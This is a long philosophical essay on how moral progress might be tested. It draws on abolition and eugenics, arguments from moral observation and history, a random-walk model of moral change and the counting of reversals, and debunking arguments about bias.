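# Testing moral progress: settling moral disagreement when reflection may reach unacceptable conclusions

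## The problem of correcting moral views by a process we trust

Philosophers who write about moral progress usually begin with the abolition of slavery. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, observes that they cite it more than any other case, and that they often seem to offer such cases to show that the topic is worth studying. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, borrows a historian's phrase to describe slavery as "the perennial institution" for millennia. The slave trade is now illegal in every country, as the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere points out in *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*. People now think of this as the correction of a mistake, and hardly ever as a change of taste.

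Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and how anyone could know them. One of its practical problems is how people could deliberately correct their moral views using a procedure they have reason to trust. This is hard because a procedure that can overturn any view might also overturn correct ones.

Suppose a free and comfortable person in 1750 had always assumed that slavery is permissible and wanted to check. Custom rested on the same assumption, and observation might have misled them further. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell explain that when a society denies a group all but the most rudimentary education and confines it to menial work, its members have few chances to show their abilities, so everyday experience seems to confirm the false belief used to justify excluding them. Sympathy is not a safe check either. Buchanan and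 Powell give the example of a letter, quoted in Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, from an aristocratic woman in pre-revolutionary France to her daughter. She writes as a caring grandmother, then mentions with approval that the leader of a local tax protest died on the wheel and that thirteen other protesters went to the gallows, though all of them were her neighbours.

That leaves argument, and philosophers disagree about how much it would have achieved. Moody-Adams, in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), holds that past societies already had the moral ideas they needed but refused to examine their practices with them. Thomas Nagel takes a similar view of slavery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* reports it. He thinks the reasons against slavery existed all along, unrecognised, and that people could have grasped them through ordinary capacities: seeing that a reason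 which applies to oneself applies to others too, resenting it when others ignore such reasons, and accepting the same complaint from them. He does not think this of every moral advance. On his account, someone living under feudalism could not have reasoned their way to the principles behind freedom of religion, because the necessary idea of political legitimacy had not yet developed. Elizabeth Anderson is less hopeful about argument. She thinks that unaccountable power produces a moral blindness which better arguments rarely cure, and she looks instead to contentious politics, including British abolitionism, to unsettle a norm enough that people start to reflect on it.

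Hindsight is a poor check on whether moral views have improved. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Whither Moral Progress?* that if we measure progress only by difference from our own present views, a random walk will look like progress. Suppose a society's moral views take an independent random step each decade, with no tendency in any direction. The expected squared distance between the views of *k* decades ago and today's views is then proportional to *k*, so on average past views appear to move closer to today's over time, although nothing has improved. If the defenders of slavery had won the argument in the nineteenth century, their descendants could have used the same measure to conclude that morality had progressed.

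### Testing a claim, a change or a process

Moral progress is a change in moral belief or practice that is an improvement. To say that it has happened is to claim both that a change took place and that it made matters morally better, two claims that Buchanan and Powell separate. Historical research can establish that a parliament banned the slave trade, but not that the ban was an improvement.

Philosophers disagree about which changes count as moral progress. In their survey *Moral progress*, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) contrast a broad conception, which includes any morally desirable change, with narrower ones. Buchanan and Powell reserve the fullest sense of the term for changes that improve people's moral capacities or result from people using them. Their test case is the emperor Caracalla's edict of 212, which gave Roman citizenship to all free adult males in Rome's territories,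 perhaps only to raise taxes and find recruits. The edict changed a practice for the better, so it meets the definition above whatever his motives were. A natural die-off of parasites that reduced disease would not meet it, because no belief or practice would have changed.

Musschenga and Meynen, in *Moral Progress*, add that for a change to count as progress, the earlier state must be causally linked to the later one. An architect who alters a design at random and happens to get a better house has made no progress in designing it. This matters when judging a method, because a lucky improvement is no reason to expect the same method to produce another.

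Moral belief and practice can also change separately. Moody-Adams treats progress in belief as a deeper grasp of existing moral concepts, and progress in practice as putting that understanding into effect in behaviour and institutions. Justice Everywhere challenges the idea that practice simply applies insights gained beforehand, and Hermann, in *The dynamics of moral progress* (2019), argues that the two kinds of change are deeply intertwined in cases like abolition. Belief and practice can still differ widely, as in the treatment of animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people in Western societies now find factory farming hard to justify, while the majority still eat its products.

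A process of reflection is any procedure that takes present moral views and returns revised ones. Examples include an evening's argument with a friend; reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they agree with each other; and the philosopher Philip Kitcher's "ideal conversation", in which everyone affected by a practice discusses it with full information and mutual sympathy. A verdict is a moral claim that such a process returns. It is unacceptable to a person who firmly rejects it because of their present values, but it can still be true. For example, the verdict that his fortune rested on a crime might well have been unacceptable to a planter in 1750.

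In these terms, the person of 1750 might be checking any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

- Testing a claim means asking whether it is true, or at least well supported. Is slavery wrong?
- Testing a change means asking whether the later state is better than the earlier one. This can have a clear answer even when both states are bad. Caracalla's edict left out slaves and women, and it was still better than what came before.
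- Testing a process means asking whether it tends to return better views than it received, over many inputs and not just in the case at hand.

Moral claims, the processes used to reach them, and changes in society need separate tests, because one can pass when another fails. A careless process can reach a true claim, and even a careful process can make a mistake in a particular case. A society can also change for the better while holding false beliefs about why the change is an improvement.

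Testing a process is the most attractive of the three for someone in 1750, since it seems possible without first knowing whether slavery is wrong. There are roughly two ways to do it, and the obvious one is to score the process on questions whose answers are already known, as one would check a thermometer in ice water. But those answers come from someone's present moral views, which the process is meant to check, so a committed slaveholder would mark down any process that condemned slavery.

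The other way is to inspect the conditions under which the process runs. Buchanan and Powell think judgements about progress are more reliable, other things being equal, when people have good factual information, don't shut out rival points of view, know something about how norms have changed before, and have safeguards against predictable bias. They single out inequality as a source of such bias. The person of 1750 could therefore ask who is missing from the discussion. But this check relies on moral assumptions more than it seems to. Buchanan and Powell say people may need to have some success in overcoming injustice before they can judge well what further progress would be, in which case the societies that most need the check would be the least able to use it.

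The historical record might show which processes work. The abolition of slavery, for instance, would be good evidence for moral reasoning if moral reasoning had brought it about. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine two arguments that reasoning causes moral progress. The first appeals to evidence that reasoning is a powerful cause of change in moral belief, and the second to particular historical episodes that reasoning is supposed to explain. They conclude that the available evidence supports none of the empirical assumptions behind either argument. Reasoning may still have contributed to abolition, but we can't cite abolition as evidence that reasoning works without first showing that reasoning helped bring it about.

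### Three claims that clash

Suppose all the same that someone has found a process of reflection worth trusting, and knows how to run it properly. Three claims about it are hard to resist:

1. The process may overturn any present moral judgement.
2. People should accept the verdict of the process when it has been properly run.
3. People should reject some verdicts, whatever process returns them.

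The argument for letting reflection overturn any moral view rests on past error. If there has been moral progress, then people used to be deeply wrong, and Sauer and colleagues describe the resulting worry that no one can rule out being deeply wrong now. Buchanan and Powell see no reason to believe that the sources of those earlier errors have gone away, citing psychological research on bias and motivated reasoning. Feeling certain about a judgement doesn't justify exempting it from review, since many slaveholders presumably felt certain too.

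A process can correct our moral views only if we accept its conclusions even when we dislike them. Someone who keeps only the results they already liked has corrected none of their views, though they may have learned a few new arguments for them.

Yet most people think there are some things that no argument would lead a decent person to believe permissible. Buchanan and Powell mention the many crimes that people have committed in the name of moral progress. If a process led to the conclusion that a society may enslave a small minority whenever this makes everyone else sufficiently better off, the natural response would be that the process had gone wrong, even if nobody could find the faulty step.

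Claims 2 and 3 conflict if we add the premise that a properly run process might return a monstrous verdict. Suppose the process runs without fault and returns the verdict about the minority, *V*. Claim 2 then requires people to accept *V*, but claim 3 requires them to reject it if it is among the verdicts that people should reject regardless of what returns them. This is a problem even if the process never returns *V*, because both claims are policies for handling whatever verdict the process returns, and nobody can adopt both while thinking that it might return *V*.

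Claim 1 matters because it seems to supply the further premise. If reflection may overturn any judgement, it may overturn the judgement that enslaving the minority is wrong. But "may" is ambiguous here. It can mean that no judgement is exempt from review, which is a rule about how to run the process, or that for every judgement some proper run would in fact reverse it, which is a prediction about results. Only the prediction yields *V*. A person could open every conviction to review and still expect some of them to survive every proper examination.

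So there are four ways out.

- *Keep some judgements fixed.* Certain convictions are then not open to revision, and the process works around them. This gives up claim 1.
- *Limit the authority of the process.* Its verdicts become evidence or advice, which a person can weigh and sometimes decline to act on. This gives up claim 2.
- *Accept the verdict.* If the run was proper, present revulsion is one more thing that reflection has corrected. This gives up claim 3.
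- *Deny that a proper process could return it.* All three claims can then stand, with claim 1 read as the rule about review, and the further premise goes.

Each response needs more detail before anyone can assess it. Someone who holds certain judgements fixed has to say which ones, using a criterion that a slaveholder in 1750 could not have used to fix his own. If someone instead denies that a proper process could return *V*, they have to define "proper" without referring to the output. Otherwise, if returning *V* alone makes a run improper, the judgement against *V* was fixed from the start, and this response is the same as holding some judgements fixed.

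### What a test would be a test of

How hard each of these is to accept depends partly on what makes a moral claim true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. On this view, slavery was wrong in 1750 whether or not anybody had noticed, and a process of reflection is a way of finding such things out. Testing the process means testing its accuracy, and even a well-run process can be mistaken. Claim 2 becomes a claim about evidence, that we should accept the verdict because the process is reliable enough. If the verdict is monstrous, we have to judge whether the process or the conviction it contradicts is more likely to be wrong. Realism doesn't settle this, because nobody can check either one directly against the moral facts. Buchanan and Powell make the related point that realists have as much reason as anyone to treat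 present moral views as provisional, unless they also believe that humans can already discern all the moral facts.

Idealising subjectivism is the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever that person would value after some idealisation, such as full information, calm, coherence or a long course of reflection, and that it is valuable *because* they would value it. Realists can agree that a perfectly informed person would value the right things, but they think that person would be recognising the things' value, whereas idealising subjectivists think the person's response is what makes them valuable. The view leaves room for error without appealing to independent moral facts, which is one of its attractions. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues against the simpler view that an act is wrong for a person just if that person disapproves of it, which would make everyone infallible,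 moral progress impossible and reflection pointless. With idealisation added, the planter of 1750 could be wrong by his own lights if he would have condemned slavery after learning more and thinking better. If he would not have, the view offers no further fact that would make him wrong. The same goes for *V*. Once the right idealisation is complete, its verdict cannot be mistaken, because there is no independent truth for it to match. A test can therefore only check whether some actual stretch of reflection comes close to that idealisation, and whether that idealisation was the right one to choose. Critics doubt that the view can settle the second question. Actual reflection always falls short of the ideal, and any estimate of how far short is a matter of somebody's subjective confidence, as Buchanan and Powell point out about the related view that valid moral norms are whatever an idealised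 procedure of reasoning would produce.

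## Testing moral views against observation and history

A physicist can discover by experiment that a theory about particles is wrong, but someone in 1750 had no obvious equivalent way to check whether slavery is permissible. If the world can test moral views at all, the evidence has to come from one of two sources, both of which philosophers have tried: what people see when they look at particular acts, or how moral views have changed over long periods.

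### The cat and the proton

In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, Gilbert Harman (1977) considers the principle that if you can have either five people alive and one dead, or one alive and five dead, you should always choose the five. The principle seems easy to confirm, since a doctor who can save either one badly injured accident victim or five others should save the five. But suppose five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy person in Room 306, in hospital for routine tests, could supply all of them. The principle implies that the doctor should cut this person up. Harman takes it that the doctor surely must not, so the case counts against the principle.

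This kind of test compares a principle with people's feelings about imagined examples. Harman notes that physicists do thought experiments too, but they can also make observations. He therefore asks whether anyone can observe that an act is wrong. In his example, you round a corner and see some young people pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You can see that this is wrong without having to work it out.

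Harman accepts that people make moral observations in one good sense of the word, where an observation is any opinion that results directly from perception. Perception always depends on concepts people already have, and even seeing children burning a cat takes some knowledge of childhood, animals and fire. A moral observation can also conflict with a principle the observer holds, and the observer then has to give up one or the other, as scientists sometimes do.

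The difference lies in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." This thought is evidence for his theory only if the best explanation of it includes a proton that really went through the chamber. If his training and expectations would explain the thought equally well without a proton, it is evidence only of them. To explain your judgement about the cat, we have to suppose that the children set fire to the cat, that you saw them, and that your moral sensibility condemns such things. We don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really was wrong.

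Harman describes moral explanation as a broken chain. In physics, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains what the physicist thought. A moral principle may explain why burning the cat is wrong, but the wrongness doesn't appear to explain the act, your reaction to it, or anything else. Even if the children burned the cat *because* it was wrong, Harman thinks their belief that it was wrong explains why they did it.

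Like moral facts, numbers don't cause anyone to perceive anything, but mathematics has indirect support because scientists need it to explain their observations. Harman thinks purely moral assumptions lack this support because nobody ever needs them to explain an observation.

If Harman is right, a moral reaction is evidence mainly about the person who has it. Slavery looked acceptable to many people who saw it every day, and their upbringing explains this whether or not slavery was acceptable. The same is true of people who are horrified by slavery now. Harman's argument weakens both reactions as evidence, so nobody can use it to decide between them.

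It doesn't follow that there are no moral facts. Harman calls that view nihilism and thinks we should take it seriously, but the argument for it assumes that we can have evidence only for hypotheses that help explain what we observe, which he thinks is too strong. We can have evidence for hypotheses about the average American citizen, for example, even though they never explain why we observe anything about a particular American. If moral claims reduce to claims about ordinary facts in some similar way, observations could be indirect evidence for or against them.

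Nicholas Sturgeon, a moral realist, denied that the chain is broken. He proposed a counterfactual test, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, of whether an assumption matters to an explanation. If the assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, then even if the assumption had been false, the fact would still have obtained and we could have explained it just as well. Sturgeon granted for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, then asked whether any good explanation of a non-moral fact relies on them.

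To apply it to the cat, we have to say what would have been different if burning the cat had not been wrong. If this act is wrong, any act exactly like it, with the same pain and the same motives, is wrong too, so something else about it would have had to differ. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) presents Sturgeon's view as being that the act would not have been cruel, and then we would not have judged it wrong. On this view, the wrongness helps explain the judgement. Sturgeon similarly argues that Hitler would never have ordered the Holocaust if he had not been morally depraved.

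Harman can reply that the cruelty alone is the explanation and the wrongness merely accompanies it. The test can't rule this out, because the two are either both present or both absent in every case it considers. In *Moral explanation*, Majors (2007) surveys this debate, including the test's limitations, and argues on separate grounds that moral properties are indispensable to explanation.

Anyone who already assumes a theory will also find that it easily passes a test like this. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. On this view, a log without phlogiston would not have burned, so phlogiston was relevant to explaining the fire, but there is no such substance. Sturgeon reasonably replies that physicists are in the same position, since the physicist who sees a proton relies on a theory that already includes protons. If he may rely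 on his physics, it isn't obvious why a moral observer may not rely on other moral views.

Sturgeon's reply would not have helped much in 1750. Consider a slaveholder who thought slavery permissible because he believed the people he enslaved were naturally inferior. He could reason that if slavery had been wrong, they would not have been inferior, he would have noticed, and he would have judged differently. He would pass the test by his own standards while being wrong about nearly everything in it. The reply works for people whose moral views are already roughly right, since they can count moral facts among the causes of their judgements. It gives no independent support to people who want a test because they wonder whether their views are roughly right.

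### Did injustice help to end slavery?

A single reaction to a single act may be too little to test a moral view. Large historical changes might be a better test if moral facts helped cause them. *Moral Explanations* defines a moral explanation as one that uses moral terms in the part that does the explaining, and gives the example that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise.

Sturgeon used a similar case. Slavery was very old, but widespread moral opposition to it arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and English- and French-speaking North America. A standard explanation is that slavery in the British and French colonies, and later in the United States, was much worse than earlier forms. On this explanation, people came to condemn slavery partly because it had become more deserving of condemnation.

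Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, makes a fuller argument about how slavery ended. Slavery conflicts sharply with slaves' basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity. Cohen thinks this is why it is unjust, since nobody with those interests would agree to it if they were free to refuse. The same conflict also makes slavery hard to sustain. Slaves run away, work as slowly as they dare and sometimes revolt, and their owners have to pay for the force that keeps them enslaved. This puts a slave society at a disadvantage against rivals without these problems.

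A natural objection is that the slaves' interests fully explain why slavery ended, so calling slavery unjust adds nothing to the explanation. Cohen disagrees. Moral conviction helped end slavery, and he holds that people came to have that conviction partly because slavery was unjust. This argument has the same structure as Sturgeon's reply to Harman, with slavery in place of the cat, so whether readers find it satisfying will depend on whether they found Sturgeon's reply satisfying.

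Even if historians accept such explanations, we may not learn much from them about what moral claims are. Sinclair treats moral explanations as "programme explanations", an idea from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Injustice could likewise make it very likely that some grievance would bring down an institution, without being an extra force alongside the grievances. Sinclair argues that expressivists, who hold that moral claims express attitudes and don't describe facts, can accept explanations like these. If so, we can't use the explanations to decide between expressivism and its rivals.

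If Cohen is right, the collapse of an institution is some evidence that it was unjust. A commenter on *Whither Moral Progress?*, who recommends Cohen's essay, suggests that we might recognise moral progress in changes that came about because earlier moral failings made a society unstable. The evidence would be weak, though. Slavery lasted for millennia, and an institution's stability depends on what its victims can do as well as on how badly it treats them. Animals in factory farms, for example, can't organise a revolt. Another commenter imagines that perfect mind control might bring slavery back. Those slaves would never revolt, and the society that kept them could last indefinitely, but it would be no more just.

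### Huemer's argument from worldwide liberalisation

Slavery is only one institution, and its end might have been a fluke, so Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, looks at many changes together. He argues that societies across the world have moved towards liberalism over the centuries. By liberalism he means a broad ethical outlook on which people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong.

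Huemer's evidence covers practices as well as attitudes. He cites estimates that other people caused between ten and thirty percent of all deaths in what he calls primitive societies. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards, and now about half of all countries are democracies. Governments stopped routinely torturing suspects and executing people for stealing cabbages. In 1804 Aaron Burr, the sitting vice-president of the United States, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over some disparaging remarks. Huemer considers such a duel unthinkable among respected politicians today. He finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

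Huemer argues that moral realism explains this trend better than its rivals. His main targets are people who offer a debunking argument, claiming that evolution or culture produced our moral beliefs for reasons unconnected with their truth. He thinks evolution can't explain the trend. If liberal values help people reproduce, it is odd that they took hundreds of thousands of years to spread. If they don't, natural selection can't account for them. And if they have only recently begun to help, the change has still been far too fast for natural selection. For example, the United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s, and a lower birth rate among racists can't plausibly explain that change.

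Culture can change that quickly, but Huemer says this leaves unexplained why cultures changed as they did. Each change might have had a separate cause. Lincoln freed most American slaves to help win a war, and perhaps slavery suited farming economies better than industrial ones. But then it would be a large coincidence that other causes made torture, conquest and the exclusion of women from voting less popular around the same time, and that all these changes fit a single moral outlook.

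On his account, moral truth removes the coincidence because people can recognise it to a limited extent. In any period a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours, and they see some of their society's errors, though rarely all. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued for religious toleration, but not for atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so they shift opinion a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there.

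Unlike Sturgeon, Huemer is willing to suppose that moral facts cause nothing. He thinks they can still explain events by making them predictable. He argues that because slavery is seriously unjust and moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, people were likely to eventually regard it as unjust. People also tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust, so they were likely to abolish slavery. He compares this with mathematics, where people have knowledge although numbers don't cause anything.

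Huemer's argument depends on the claim that moral beliefs become more accurate. If the defenders of slavery had won, their descendants could have made the same claim and said that people accepted slavery because it was just. Huemer's best reply is an independent point about bias. It is easy to see why evolution and group loyalty would lead people to believe that their own group matters more, or that conquest is glorious. Liberal beliefs go against those biases, so they look more like the result of careful thought. This is some evidence in their favour, but it doesn't show that they are true, because beliefs that avoid these biases can still be wrong for other reasons.

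### Explaining the trend without moral truth

Antirealists, in Huemer's use of the word, hold either that there are no objective moral truths or that nobody knows any. They can reply that the coincidence he points to, dozens of trends going the same way, is less remarkable because the trends were not independent. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to one strengthened opposition to the other. Campaigners for women's rights and for racial equality in the United States borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Countries also copied and pressured one another. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together, with the Second World War fresh in their minds. Forty countries that adopt a value because they influenced one another provide much less evidence for it than forty countries that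 adopt it independently.

The countries also had causes in common. Many became richer, healthier, better educated and more dependent on trade over the same period, and prosperous people have less reason to fight over resources. Market economies made it easier to imagine doing without slaves by offering wage labour as a workable alternative. On many accounts, moral norms exist to solve problems of cooperation. If so, societies facing similar problems should arrive at similar norms, much as they arrive at similar traffic rules.

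On this account, arguments can also change minds without anyone detecting an independent moral truth, because people dislike inconsistency. If someone condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat, a friend can ask what the difference is, and the meat eater will feel some pressure to find one or change their mind. The same demand to treat like cases alike helped groups campaigning for rights that others already had. But it doesn't fully explain why the changes were liberal, because a person can also restore consistency by treating everyone equally badly. To explain that, antirealists have to rely on the other causes and on what people learned from events such as the world wars.

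The timing of abolition also favors explanations based on changes in the economy and in who could take part in public debate. Those changes happened at about the right time, whereas people had made moral arguments against slavery long before abolitionism became a mass movement. If recognizing a moral truth was the main cause of abolition, it is puzzling that it took so long to work. Huemer's account of successive reformers can explain why opinion changes gradually, but it does little to explain why opinion changed in that particular century.

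*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests a more specific rival, that people in industrial societies return in many ways to the values of foragers as they grow richer. Huemer considers the related idea that genes incline people to liberal values when they are prosperous, but he sees no reason why evolution would have produced such genes. He also observes that past aristocrats were rich and secure, yet were usually the ones oppressing everybody else. The forager hypothesis at least partly answers the evolutionary objection, since humans lived as foragers for most of their history, but the aristocrats remain a problem for any theory that relies on wealth alone.

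The philosopher Michael Smith argues, much as Huemer does, that the tendency of moral debate to produce agreement is evidence for mind-independent moral facts. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that people can come to agree through causes other than reasoning, so a realist needs a separate argument that they agreed for the right reasons. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* goes further, holding that cultural evolution explains the origins of modern moral improvements and that realism can't account for moral progress.

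The rival explanations weaken Huemer's argument more than they weaken realism. A realist can accept every cause on the antirealist's list. For example, when people who had no voice join a debate, an antirealist expects views to change because there are new attitudes to accommodate, and a realist can expect the same change because the newcomers know things that the others had missed. But Huemer's argument depends on the claim that the trend would be a coincidence if there were no moral truths behind it, and with so many shared causes available, it probably wouldn't be.

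### The random-walk objection

So far both sides have assumed that there is a trend to explain. Huemer gives three reasons for thinking it is not a random walk: the changes fit one coherent outlook, have continued in the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly every society. But a random walk can look like a trend, as Yudkowsky warned in *Whither Moral Progress?*, and simple mathematics shows how strong this illusion can be.

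Suppose a society has an answer, yes or no, to each of a large number of moral questions. In every generation each answer flips with probability p, independently of the others and with no preference for either side. Let aₙ be the expected share of questions on which today's views agree with those of n generations ago. If we go back one more generation, an agreement survives with probability 1 − p, and a disagreement turns into an agreement with probability p. So

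aₙ₊₁ = (1 − p)aₙ + p(1 − aₙ) = p + (1 − 2p)aₙ.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives aₙ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2p)(aₙ − ½). The amount by which agreement exceeds one half therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p with each generation. Today's views agree with themselves completely, so a₀ = 1, and

aₙ = ½(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ).

Nothing in the model improves over time, yet with p = 0.1 we would agree with people ten generations ago on 55% of questions, with people five generations ago on 66%, and with our parents' generation on 90%. A historian who judged the past by our views would describe a society that began with little more than half the right answers and steadily gained more. A historian five generations ago would have drawn the same curve rising towards the views of their own time. Agreement also falls after the present, so people five generations from now will disagree with us on about a third of the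 questions. Yudkowsky jokes that someone who took the rising curve at face value would extrapolate it and predict that the future will differ from the present even less than the present does.

So agreement with our own views is not evidence that moral change has a direction. But some of Huemer's data count against the random model. If every country starts with the illiberal answer to some question, random flipping will make the world more liberal at first, because countries can only switch to the liberal answer, but the liberal share will level off at about half. Random flipping would produce roughly Huemer's figure for democracy, which went from no countries to about half of them, but not his figure for slavery, which is now illegal in every country.

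### Counting reversals

A commenter on the same post proposes a more general test, which is to take moral judgements that have changed, follow each one from as early a date as possible, and count how often it flipped. A random process should produce more flips than even a noisy process with a direction.

In the model, the number of flips per question follows a binomial distribution. With p = 0.1 and ten generations, the chance of no flips is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 39%. That leaves 26% of questions that flip at least twice, so that society gives up an answer and later goes back to it. If change runs only one way, no question does this. The length of the record makes a great difference:

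| Generations | Agreement between start and end | Questions that flip at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 76% | 3% |
| 5 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 55% | 26% |
| 30 | 50% | 82% |

This is why the commenter wants an early starting date. Over three generations, a random process and a one-way process look almost the same, so we learn very little from the disappearance of some prejudice since the 1950s. Over ten generations, the test works quite well and tolerates some noise. Suppose every question starts on the same side, with a 0.1 chance per generation of flipping to the other side but only a 0.01 chance of flipping back. Then about 3% of questions flip at least twice. With a hundred independent questions, we could easily tell 3 such questions from 26.

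We would also have to know how fast views change. If p is 0.02, fewer than 2% of questions flip twice in ten generations, even though the process is completely random. A low number of reversals is evidence against randomness only if views have changed many times, so we have to count all flips as well as reversals.

Another commenter points out that there could be few reversals without any overall direction. People might change their views at random but try not to return to a position they have already rejected. If a question had only two possible answers, they would then change their answer at most once, so there would be no reversals even though chance alone had decided which answers changed. Huemer's point about coherence helps here, because such a process would not favour changes that fit together. It would help more if he had described the liberal outlook before looking at which changes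 occurred.

Suppose nonetheless that we ran the count on a large and fair set of questions and found almost no reversals. This would be good evidence that moral change has a direction, at least in the sense that societies seldom go back, but no evidence that the change was an improvement. If we swapped yes and no on every question, so that each society in the record held the opposite of what it really held, the number of reversals would be the same. It would also be the same if we ran history backwards, from universal abolition to universal slavery. A society that took away one group's rights after another and never restored any would have no reversals.

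A fair set of questions is hard to find in any case. Huemer's summary lists nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. If we picked nine questions at random from the model with p = 0.1, the chance that none of them flipped more than once in ten generations would be 0.736⁹, or about 6%. But people who want examples of moral change tend to think of questions on which we now disagree with our ancestors, and those are the questions that flipped an odd number of times. In the model, 87% of them flipped exactly once, so the chance that nine such questions show no reversal is about 28%. The absence of reversals from a list of this kind would therefore be unremarkable even if moral change were random.

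The number of changes counted also depends on the dates and wording chosen. The record shows one change to democracy if it starts in 1800, but a record for Athens that starts in the fifth century BC includes the end of one democracy and, much later, the start of another. Huemer himself mentions that ancient Greeks were more likely to accept homosexuality than people in strongly Christian or Islamic communities today, which suggests at least one illiberal change and, in some countries, a later change back. Capital punishment may show one long decline across a continent but several reversals in one of its countries.

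Some questions never reach the list because people have stopped thinking of them as moral questions. Several commenters on *Whither Moral Progress?* describe moral progress as a widening circle of beings who count. One reply cites an essay against this idea, and the discussion turns to gods and the dead, who once had serious claims on the living and now have few. A defender of the widening circle answers that gods and dead people don't exist, so nobody has lost a place in it. That may be right, but it relies on a present-day view of who exists, and many people in 1750 would have disagreed with that view.

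## Signs of improvement that do not assume the answer

Counting reversals can show at most that moral change has a direction. To learn whether that direction is an improvement, the two sides of a moral dispute would need a sign they could check without first agreeing on who is right. A slaveholder and an abolitionist in 1800 disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, but they could have agreed about whether slaves tried to escape. Philosophers have proposed five signs of this kind: the old view rested on a factual error, bias explains the old view, people who know both views move only towards the new one, the new view succeeds when people try it, or the change solves a problem that those affected recognise.

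Abolition is an easy case because almost everyone now approves of it, but eugenics is harder. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 for improving the human stock through selective breeding, and in the early twentieth century many educated people in Britain and the United States, on the left as well as the right, considered it a moral advance. They thought that leaving people free to have children regardless of heredity was sentimental and unfair to future generations. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. Judging the five signs by these two cases relies on present moral views, so it can't prove that any of the signs is reliable. But anyone who rejects eugenics has reason to distrust a test that eugenics would have passed.

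### A factual error behind the old view

Many moral views depend on factual beliefs. We can identify such a belief, check whether it is true, and ask whether people would still hold the moral view without it. If the belief is false and they wouldn't, the view has lost its support.

Defenders of American slavery wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson answers that slaves continually escaped to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. A slaveholder could accept this evidence without first accepting that slavery was wrong.

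The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, gives a reason to expect many errors like this one. People who do terrible things seldom reject basic moral principles outright. The Nazis claimed that their victims were not really of the same species, had committed dreadful crimes, or were a mortal danger to others, rather than arguing that murder was fine. Taylor therefore thinks we should argue against such excuses. Opponents of women's equality, for example, often conceded that women are human beings with a claim to equal status but said that they were unfortunately less able, an excuse people refuted by letting women try.

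But correcting an error only removes one reason for holding the old view, and people who hold it may find another. Both sides also have to agree on which facts matter. The evidence about escapes is useless against a slaveholder who doesn't care whether slaves are content. And someone who defends abolition solely by proving that slaves are as intelligent as their owners seems to concede that it would be permissible to enslave less intelligent people.

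The abolitionists made factual mistakes too. Guelzo, reviewing the historian Seymour Drescher's work, describes British abolition as a campaign to prove that free labour is naturally superior to slave labour, when the statistics suggested that slave plantations were ideally suited to certain climates and crops. Most abolitionists would presumably still have condemned slavery after seeing the figures, so their view didn't rest on the error. But a slaveholder could say the same about his own view, and it is hard to check what either would have believed if their mistakes had been corrected.

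### Bias or interest behind the old view

The debunking arguments that Huemer set out to answer can also be used to test a single moral view. We look for what caused someone to hold the view, then ask whether the same cause would have led them to hold it even if it were false. A planter's income, for instance, would probably have led him to think slavery permissible whether or not it was.

Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use this kind of argument against some common moral intuitions. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people say you shouldn't, though most would turn a switch to send it down a side track where it kills one person. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such cases and found more activity in regions associated with emotion when the harm was close and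 personal. Singer suggests that evolution gave us a strong reaction to pushing and hitting because our distant ancestors could kill in those ways but not with a switch. He concludes that we should give the reaction little weight, since it makes no moral difference how long ago a method of killing became available.

That last step is a moral claim, and brain scans can't support it. Selim Berker has objected that the argument rests mostly on this claim. Every debunking argument needs some view about which influences distort moral judgement and which inform it. Sympathy for a suffering person, for example, could do either.

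Sharon Street applies the argument to moral beliefs in general. She argues that natural selection has influenced all of them, so moral realists have to say how this influence relates to the independent moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, our beliefs could be mostly true only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths, they are proposing a scientific hypothesis, and it is worse than the simpler one that certain attitudes helped people cooperate and raise children. Street takes this as a reason to give up realism and keep morality. Like Harman's argument about observation, her argument does not help us choose between an old moral view and a new one.

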